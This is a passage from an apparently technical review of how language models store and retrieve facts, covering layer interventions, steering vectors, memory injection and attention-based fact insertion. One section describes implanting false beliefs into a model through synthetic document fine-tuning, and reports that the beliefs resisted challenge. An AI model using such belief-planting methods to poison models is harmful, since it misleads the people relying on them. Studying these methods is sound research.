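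In the two tasks examined most closely, removing the wrong labels required changes to 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Changing a single layer usually had less than 15% of the effect of changing them all. The most important layers varied by task, and deeper layers mattered more for tasks on which the model generalised well. A wrong label is much simpler than a fact about a city, but these results make it less likely that any kind of memorised content has one fixed location.

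Dankers and Titov also checked their methods on models in which they had confined the wrong labels to two known layers. Replacing or retraining layers identified the right ones almost every time. Probes were less accurate, as was a method based on gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each weight would affect the error. Their top choice was correct only a little over 60% of the time. This supports giving more weight to interventions than to probes, although the test favoured methods that change whole layers.

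The content of a newly learned fact comes from the weights of whichever layers supply it. Even if a topic representation changed what the late layers retrieve, it would therefore not supply the fact itself.

### How deeply a model accepts a new fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models treat implanted claims like facts from pretraining. The paper calls this "belief depth", which is unrelated to layer depth. It covers whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether its internal representation of the claim resembles that of a true statement.

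They tried to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some described believable news events dated after the model's training data ended. Others were false accounts of earlier events or false technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

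Slocum and colleagues compared three methods. The first stated the claim in the instructions at the start of the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second, AlphaEdit, edits the weights associated with a subject, as ROME does. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true.

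The third method mixed 40,000 ordinary web texts with the generated documents and put the same marker at the start of every generated document. Without these measures, the model brought up the claim in answers to unrelated questions. This resembles the constant topic bias that Minder, Dumas and colleagues weakened by adding web text. The model still learned the claim with both measures, which is further evidence that a fact can survive when the general bias towards its topic weakens.

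To test the claim about cakes, Slocum and colleagues had the model write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted 450 degrees better than the usual 350. The prompt and the synthetic documents both led to answers that fitted the false claims, although less often for the least plausible ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce such answers. The claims about recent news are weaker evidence, because even the unedited model's answers often fitted the false version better.

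These results qualify the findings of Zhang and colleagues. Although the synthetic documents can state a claim openly, the model still used it in questions several steps removed. A directly stated fact can therefore become usable if the texts are varied enough. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of a single description. But they used 40,000 documents for one claim, whereas the narrative text had ten sentences per fact.

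The test for the third part of belief depth used linear probes and an analysis of the model's active features. Claims implanted with synthetic documents often had representations similar to those of genuine knowledge. Claims from the prompt remained distinguishable from genuine knowledge, as did implanted claims that contradicted basic knowledge, even when the model used them in its answers. A model can therefore use a claim while representing it differently from what it learned in pretraining.

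The methods differed more clearly when the models were challenged. In one challenge, the model's instructions stated that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. In another, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns. Models given the claim in the prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on synthetic documents usually defended it, except for some of the least plausible claims.

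The model fine-tuned on the false claim about gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. The old fact was evidently still available after fine-tuning, and the form of the request determined whether the model relied on it or on the new one. The model selected among stored associations, as in the index account, except that it learned one of them during fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

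## What happens when a topic or a fact is added to the activations

After fine-tuning, it is hard to tell what a model had already learned. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream avoids this problem because it leaves the weights unchanged. If the model then gives an answer it did not learn in pretraining, the new content must have come from the vector. But the vector may only have helped retrieve the answer if the model had learned it and failed to produce it before.

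### Turning a sentence into a vector

Jumle ran this kind of test with 41 statements that a user might make. Twelve were facts, such as the name of a dog, and 15 were broad preferences, such as being vegetarian. Eight were dislikes, and six were more specific items, such as a home country. Each statement had three ordinary follow-up messages. For "I can't stand jazz music", one follow-up was "I want to discover some new music."

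The model processes each follow-up twice, once after the statement and once with a reference text or nothing in the statement's place. The shift is a weighted average of the differences between the two residual streams over the tokens of the follow-up:

Δ = Σₜ wₜ (hₜ,with − hₜ,reference)

The weights wₜ add up to 1. They are largest where the model, without the statement, is least certain of the next token.

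Each shift also needs a key. Jumle computes it by averaging the activations over the follow-up without the statement and rescaling them so that features common to all conversations count for little. The key therefore represents the situation, such as someone asking about music, and not the dislike of jazz. A matrix M links the keys to the shifts, as in the linear memory described earlier.

In a later conversation, the model computes a query q from the user's words in the same way. If q is similar enough to a stored key, the memory changes the residual stream to

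h̃ = h + α M q

where α is the strength. Otherwise it adds nothing. Jumle did this at layers 20, 21 and 23 of the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B and at layers 27, 28 and 31 of the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B.

The similarity check worked well. At strength 2, about 98% of the replies to 50 unrelated prompts matched the replies without the memory, token for token. When Jumle removed the check, only 6% and 10% matched. The memory acting in the wrong conversations therefore does not explain the poor results with the stored facts.

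### Why a fixed average loses the fact

When a fact is in the prompt, attention can return to it for each new question and retrieve the relevant information, which a stored shift can't do. Jumle argues that averaging preserves only the part of a statement's effect that is the same for every later question.

The invented example below shows why this is a problem for facts. It lists how much "My dog's name is Pepper" might change the scores of three possible answers.

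| Question | "Pepper" | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What's my dog's name? | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Is my dog called Pepper? | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| Is my dog called Max? | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Average | +2 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the average makes "Pepper" more likely after all three questions and doesn't help the model choose between "Yes" and "No". Averaging would preserve information about vegetarianism better, because being vegetarian favours tofu over steak in almost any question about food.

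Unlike in this example, the actual memory contains three shifts, so M q can mix them in different proportions, although this is still far less flexible than attention. Jumle also recorded the shifts over the user's words, never at the position where the model begins its answer, which may be part of the reason facts failed. He describes his account as an interpretation that fits the results, not a proof.

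### A word without a usable fact

Jumle applied the logit lens to the stored shifts, although this readout is less reliable before the last layers. Halfway through the network, the median rank of the fact's word was about 70,000 out of 248,000. The word ranked among the top ten tokens only from a relative depth of 0.83 onward in the 2B model and 0.875 in the 9B model. At that depth, the shift seems to contain a word the model is about to output.

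To test whether the models could use the facts, he gave them requests such as "Write a short birthday message to my sister", where the reply needs to include the name even though the user doesn't ask for it. Qwen3.5-9B judged whether each reply, including its own, was coherent and used the name correctly. With the fact in the prompt, 96% of the 2B model's replies and 98% of the 9B model's replies passed. With the memory, the highest pass rates were 15% and 12%, respectively, both at strength 1.

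When the vector was added at higher strength, replies mentioned the name more often but used it no better. At strength 2, 89% and 86% of replies mentioned the fact without using it properly, and most of these repeated the word in a loop. On yes/no questions, the vector pushed the 9B model towards "Yes" regardless of the right answer. The model's margin for the right answer rose by 0.78 when that answer was "Yes" and fell by 0.73 when it was "No".

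These results apply only to late layers. Jumle chose them after a preliminary test on layers 4 to 23 of the 2B model, in which only the last five layers showed effects specific to a fact. A vector added this late leaves the model few layers in which to combine it with a question or look anything up, so the main experiment can't show what a topic vector does in the middle layers. A vector can carry a usable new fact in earlier layers, as the trained vector for "City 12345" did, although only when it was added at the codename.

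### How a dislike of jazz became a liking

A shift contains whatever differs between the statement and the reference, so the choice of reference determines what the memory keeps. Jumle compared three references for the dislikes: the opposite statement ("I'm a huge jazz fan"), the average over eight statements of the same form (such as "I can't stand rock music"), and nothing.

Suppose that mentioning jazz adds 5 to the score of "jazz", and that a positive or negative attitude adds or subtracts 1. These numbers are invented, but they reflect earlier findings that models represent negation weakly. The three shifts are then:

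- With the opposite subtracted: (5 − 1) − (5 + 1) = −2
- With the alternatives subtracted: (5 − 1) − (0 − 1) = 5
- With nothing subtracted: 5 − 1 = 4

Only the first shift makes jazz less likely. Subtracting the alternatives cancels "I can't stand", which they all share, and leaves the concept of jazz.

The models behaved in the same way. A coherent reply scores +1 if it fits the user's taste and −1 if it goes against it. A positive number in the table means that replies moved away from what the user dislikes.

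| Subtracted reference | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite statement | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| The average of the alternatives | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| Nothing | −0.25 | −0.31 |

When Jumle subtracted the alternatives and asked for music to cook to, the 9B model recommended "Jazz Classics" with Miles Davis and Bill Evans. The comparison covered only seven dislikes for the smaller model and eight for the larger one, but subtracting the alternatives moved every item in the wrong direction. The logit lens also showed that the late-layer shifts pointed towards the disliked thing. For preferences stated positively, all three references pushed in the right direction, because the concept and the attitude towards it agree.

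This is topic priming from a new statement. The vector makes jazz more likely but loses the relation between jazz and the user, as co-occurrence knowledge would. Subtracting the average of other topics is also a natural way to isolate a topic vector, so a vector made this way may preserve especially little of what a text says about its topic.

### Predictions that failed

Jumle made six predictions before the main runs, and four held on both models. The prediction that broad preferences would carry over failed on both. It required a gain at strengths 1 and 2 and a clear difference from control vectors. At strength 1, adding the memory raised the score by 0.20 in the 2B model and 0.11 in the 9B model, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the statement was in the prompt. At strength 2, the judge found 61% of the 2B model's replies and 41% of the 9B model's replies incoherent, and the gain was no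 longer clearly above zero.

Jumle's other failed prediction was that accuracy on yes/no questions about facts would not change. At strength 2, the 2B model's accuracy fell by 0.15. This breaks the rule he had set, but it is hardly a sign that the model had begun to use the facts.

The failure for preferences depends on the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, which was one of the two models tested. Jumle later added three judges from other model families, and by their majority vote preferences did carry over at strength 2, with gains of 0.36 and 0.28. He excluded one of the three from his conclusions as unreliable, because 48% of the replies it marked as using a fact didn't contain the fact's word. He also did not carry out a planned human check. The failure for facts is more secure, since every judge that passed the check for the fact's word found it.

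### Restoring a missing recall step

Adding a vector produces the right answer more easily if the model has already stored that answer. In *Memory Injections*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that refer to their subject indirectly. GPT-2 does poorly on "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", although it can identify the reef as the Great Barrier Reef and complete a sentence that names it. They suspected that the model had stored both facts but failed to retrieve the reef's name when the prompt left it out.

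To supply the name, they added up the output-layer vectors for the tokens of "The Great Barrier Reef", scaled the sum, and added it to an attention layer's output. At layer 9 of the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, this raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%. Adding common words chosen without regard to the question lowered the probability of the right answer on average for most parts of speech, so adding just any word wasn't enough. The vector contained the reef's name, but the link from the reef to Australia had to come from the model.

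Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, repeated the experiment on larger models with a different vector. They ran two versions of a prompt, one that names the missing subject and one that doesn't, and computed

m = h_explicit − h_implicit

at a chosen layer. They then added τm to the run without the name, where τ is the strength. The first set of questions consists of handwritten prompts like the one about the reef. The second comes from 2WikiMultiHop, a collection of two-step questions such as the country of citizenship of a film's director. The table gives the average probability of the right answer and the best combination of layer and strength. Layer numbers start at 0.

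| Model and questions | Without the name | With the name in the prompt | With the best vector | Gain | Layer | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, handwritten | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.132 | 1.6× | 10 of 12 | 1 |
| GPT-2, 2WikiMultiHop | 0.00074 | 0.00062 | 0.00086 | 1.2× | 0 of 12 | 4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, handwritten | 0.430 | 0.605 | 0.605 | 1.4× | 31 of 32 | 1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, 2WikiMultiHop | 0.013 | 0.056 | 0.083 | 6.6× | 17 of 32 | 4 |
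| LLaMA-3-70B, handwritten | 0.477 | 0.600 | 0.601 | 1.3× | 79 of 80 | 1 |
| LLaMA-3-70B, 2WikiMultiHop | 0.029 | 0.112 | 0.146 | 5.1× | 78 of 80 | 2 |

The largest gains start from very low probabilities. Even after a 6.6-fold increase, the 8B model gives the right answer a probability of only 8%.

Pettyjohn and colleagues treat GPT-2's result on 2WikiMultiHop as a null result. Naming the subject made the right answer slightly less likely, so the difference between the two prompts couldn't contain anything helpful. Sakarvadia and colleagues had already measured the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. A plausible reason is that the model hasn't stored the citizenship of obscure film directors, so there is no fact to retrieve. The wording may also contribute, because the questions come from templates and are often ungrammatical.

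For the handwritten questions, Pettyjohn and colleagues interpret the gains as restoring a missing recall step, because the vector raised the probability only to the level reached with the name in the prompt. The arithmetic makes this reading doubtful at the layers where the gains were largest. At strength 1,

h_implicit + (h_explicit − h_implicit) = h_explicit

so the vector simply replaces the activation with the one from the explicit prompt. In the last layer, that activation already contains the model's answer. The recall took place in the explicit run, and the vector carried its result across. The same procedure would work for "Pepper" if one of the two prompts contained the dog's name, although pretraining never supplied that fact.

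The result at layer 17 of the 8B model is better evidence that the model recalls the fact after the vector is added, because 14 layers follow. At strength 4, adding the vector there made the right answer more probable than naming the subject in the prompt did. But such a strong vector disturbs the model's other predictions. At layer 19, close to this optimum, the most likely next word stayed the same in only 17% of cases. The right answer's probability could also have risen because the vector favoured nationalities in general, "German" and "Danish" as well as "Dutch".

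In the 70B model, the best layer for the 2WikiMultiHop questions was close to the end at every strength tested. For the handwritten questions, layer 79 was best at strength 1, but Pettyjohn and colleagues also report an optimum at layer 55 of 80, presumably at strength 2. The best layer therefore varies with the model, the questions and the strength, so the experiment is only limited evidence that the middle layers play a special role.

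Besides whether the fact was in pretraining, memory injection and Jumle's experiment differ in how they compute the vector they add. Pettyjohn and colleagues compute a vector for one question and add it to that same question, so nothing specific to the question is averaged away. Jumle averages over one set of messages and adds the result to others. His lower success with new facts may be due as much to this difference as to the facts being new.

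### The average of a whole document

If a topic representation selects among facts learned in pretraining, adding a vector made from a document should help a model recall what it knows about the document's subject. *RSCE* (2026) describes a method that comes close to testing this. The method averages the residual stream over all tokens of a document at an intermediate layer, then adds the average to the activations while the model answers a question without the document. It was designed to avoid processing a long document again for each question.

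With only the vector added, the model answered worse than it did from the question alone. The paper calls this interference and reports that steering a model's behaviour does not cause it. To recover precise facts, the method adds a short block of text that states them. With this text, the method scored 0.333 on Llama 8B for overlap with the correct answers, about the same as the 0.334 for a competing method that keeps selected tokens of the document. On Llama 70B, it scored well below the competing method, at 0.365 against 0.539.

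The vector doesn't contain the document's facts in usable form because it is an average. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention's keys and values are exact projections of the residual stream, so a model can recompute them without error from one residual vector per token. Averaging those vectors discards the information about which token contributed what.

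However, the model did worse with the vector than with the question alone, and lost information by itself should not cause that. The topic may have favoured the wrong facts. Suppose a model is asked which planet Titan orbits, and it gives "Saturn" a score of 4.0 and "Neptune" 3.5. A document mostly about Neptune might add 1 to "Saturn" and 2 to "Neptune", so the model would answer "Neptune". This would still be topic priming, but it would hide a fact the model knows.

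The vector might also change whether the model recalls its answer or copies it from the text. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) constructs a vector from the average difference in activations between prompts that lead a model to recall an answer and prompts that lead it to copy one. That vector switches models between the two, and copying is easier to induce than recall. A single vector can work across the 27 kinds of relation it was averaged over because the choice between recalling and copying is the same for all of them. The average of a document's activations may likewise push the model towards copying when there is no document to copy from. A third possibility is that a large constant vector disrupts the later layers whatever its content.

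These explanations can be tested by adding other vectors. A vector from a different document on the same subject should do as much harm as the original if the harm comes from pushing the model towards copying, but less if it comes from the original document favouring particular wrong names. A random vector of the same length would show how much harm comes from disrupting the activations in general. Until these tests separate the causes, the result is evidence against the simple expectation that adding a topic improves recall, but not against every form of selection.

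### New facts as keys and values

*Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) added new facts to a frozen Qwen3-4B with much more success. The system extracts a statement such as "My husband Mark is a doctor" and stores it in a table outside the model. When a question arrives, small trained networks select the relevant entry. The system then adds "doctor" as an extra key and value in the attention of layer 35 of 36, so the model can attend to it like another token.

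A small network produces the key. The value needs no training, because Wind uses the output layer's own vector for the answer token:

v = α ‖h‖ W_token / ‖W_token‖

This is the direction of "doctor" in the output layer, scaled by the length of the residual stream. Wind had earlier trained a network to produce the values. The network worked on all 68 training facts but on none of eight new ones, while output-layer vectors worked on seven of those eight.

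Wind compared this method with earlier attempts that blended the fact into the residual stream directly.

| How the fact entered the model | Layer | Relative depth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the residual stream | 30 of 36 | 0.83 | 91% |
| Added to the residual stream | 35 of 36 | 0.97 | 62%, with repeated words |
| As an attention key and value | 35 of 36 | 0.97 | About 100% |

The near-perfect score covers only the last step, in which the model receives the answer and has to produce it. The complete system was 94.4% accurate on 54 clean test cases but 57.6% accurate on all 132, mainly because it often misclassified the relation in a statement. The test is also less demanding than Jumle's. Networks outside the model choose the fact and carry out any chained lookup, so the model only has to output one word and doesn't have to use "doctor" as a premise.

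### Depth or form of delivery

Both methods acted at layer 35, so depth can't explain the difference between 62% and nearly 100%. Depth does matter for blending, which worked best at layer 30 and less well at earlier and later layers.

It would be tempting to conclude that attention made the difference. With one attention head, and leaving out its output matrix, an extra key and value change the head's output from a to

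w v + (1 − w) a

where w, between 0 and 1, is the share of attention that the new key receives. Since w depends on the match between the key and the model's current query, attention can use the fact for one question and ignore it for another. A vector added to the residual stream has the same size whatever the question.

But Wind also changed two other things. The successful method used output-layer vectors as values, whereas blending used embeddings of the fact. The successful method also supplied the fact only while the model was producing the first token of its answer. Wind reports that without this restriction, the attention method also produced loops such as "Mark Mark Mark". Supplying the fact through attention therefore didn't prevent repetition by itself, and the timing must account for at least part of the improvement.

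The timing may also explain some of Jumle's failures. His memory kept adding the "Pepper" vector after the model had already written "Pepper", so the word stayed likely at the following positions. Adding the vector only once might stop the model from repeating the word. It probably wouldn't help with "Is my dog called Max?", because saying "Pepper" doesn't answer that question, even at the right moment.

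An experimenter could separate the explanations by adding the output-layer vector for "doctor" directly to the residual stream at layer 35, for the first token only. If accuracy were again close to 100%, attention would not be needed to produce a single word. Repeating both methods at layer 30 would show whether depth matters when timing and content are held constant. A yes/no test such as "Is Mark a teacher?" would show whether attention at least makes the fact more usable.

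Jumle's follow-up experiment gives a better reason to think that attention matters for using a fact. He ran two prompts that differed only in the dog's name, Pepper or Rocky, followed by a question about the name. When he copied the activation at the name's position from the first prompt into the second, the model's preference switched completely from "Rocky" to "Pepper". Copying the activation at the word "dog" in the question had no effect at any layer. This was true of both models he tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B, though he used only seven facts. In the second model, copying the name's activation became much less effective from layer 19 of 24, presumably because attention had already moved the information about the name to later positions.

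An activation can thus carry a fact that the model didn't learn in pretraining, as long as the activation is at a position that attention can read from. When the fact was in the prompt, the models could also use it as a premise, which they could never do with the averaged shift.

Even a very late layer can add new content that depends on the question if its weights are changed, because changed weights, unlike a constant vector, respond differently to different inputs. *Encoding Context into LLM Weights* (2026) writes a text into the MLP weights of the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, at about the depth where Jumle added his vectors. In an ablation, the method scored zero on two tasks without this step, so the prompt that normally calls up the text wasn't supplying the answers. In another comparison, changing the attention weights of the last three layers raised accuracy on a continuation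 task from 48.8% to 72.0%.
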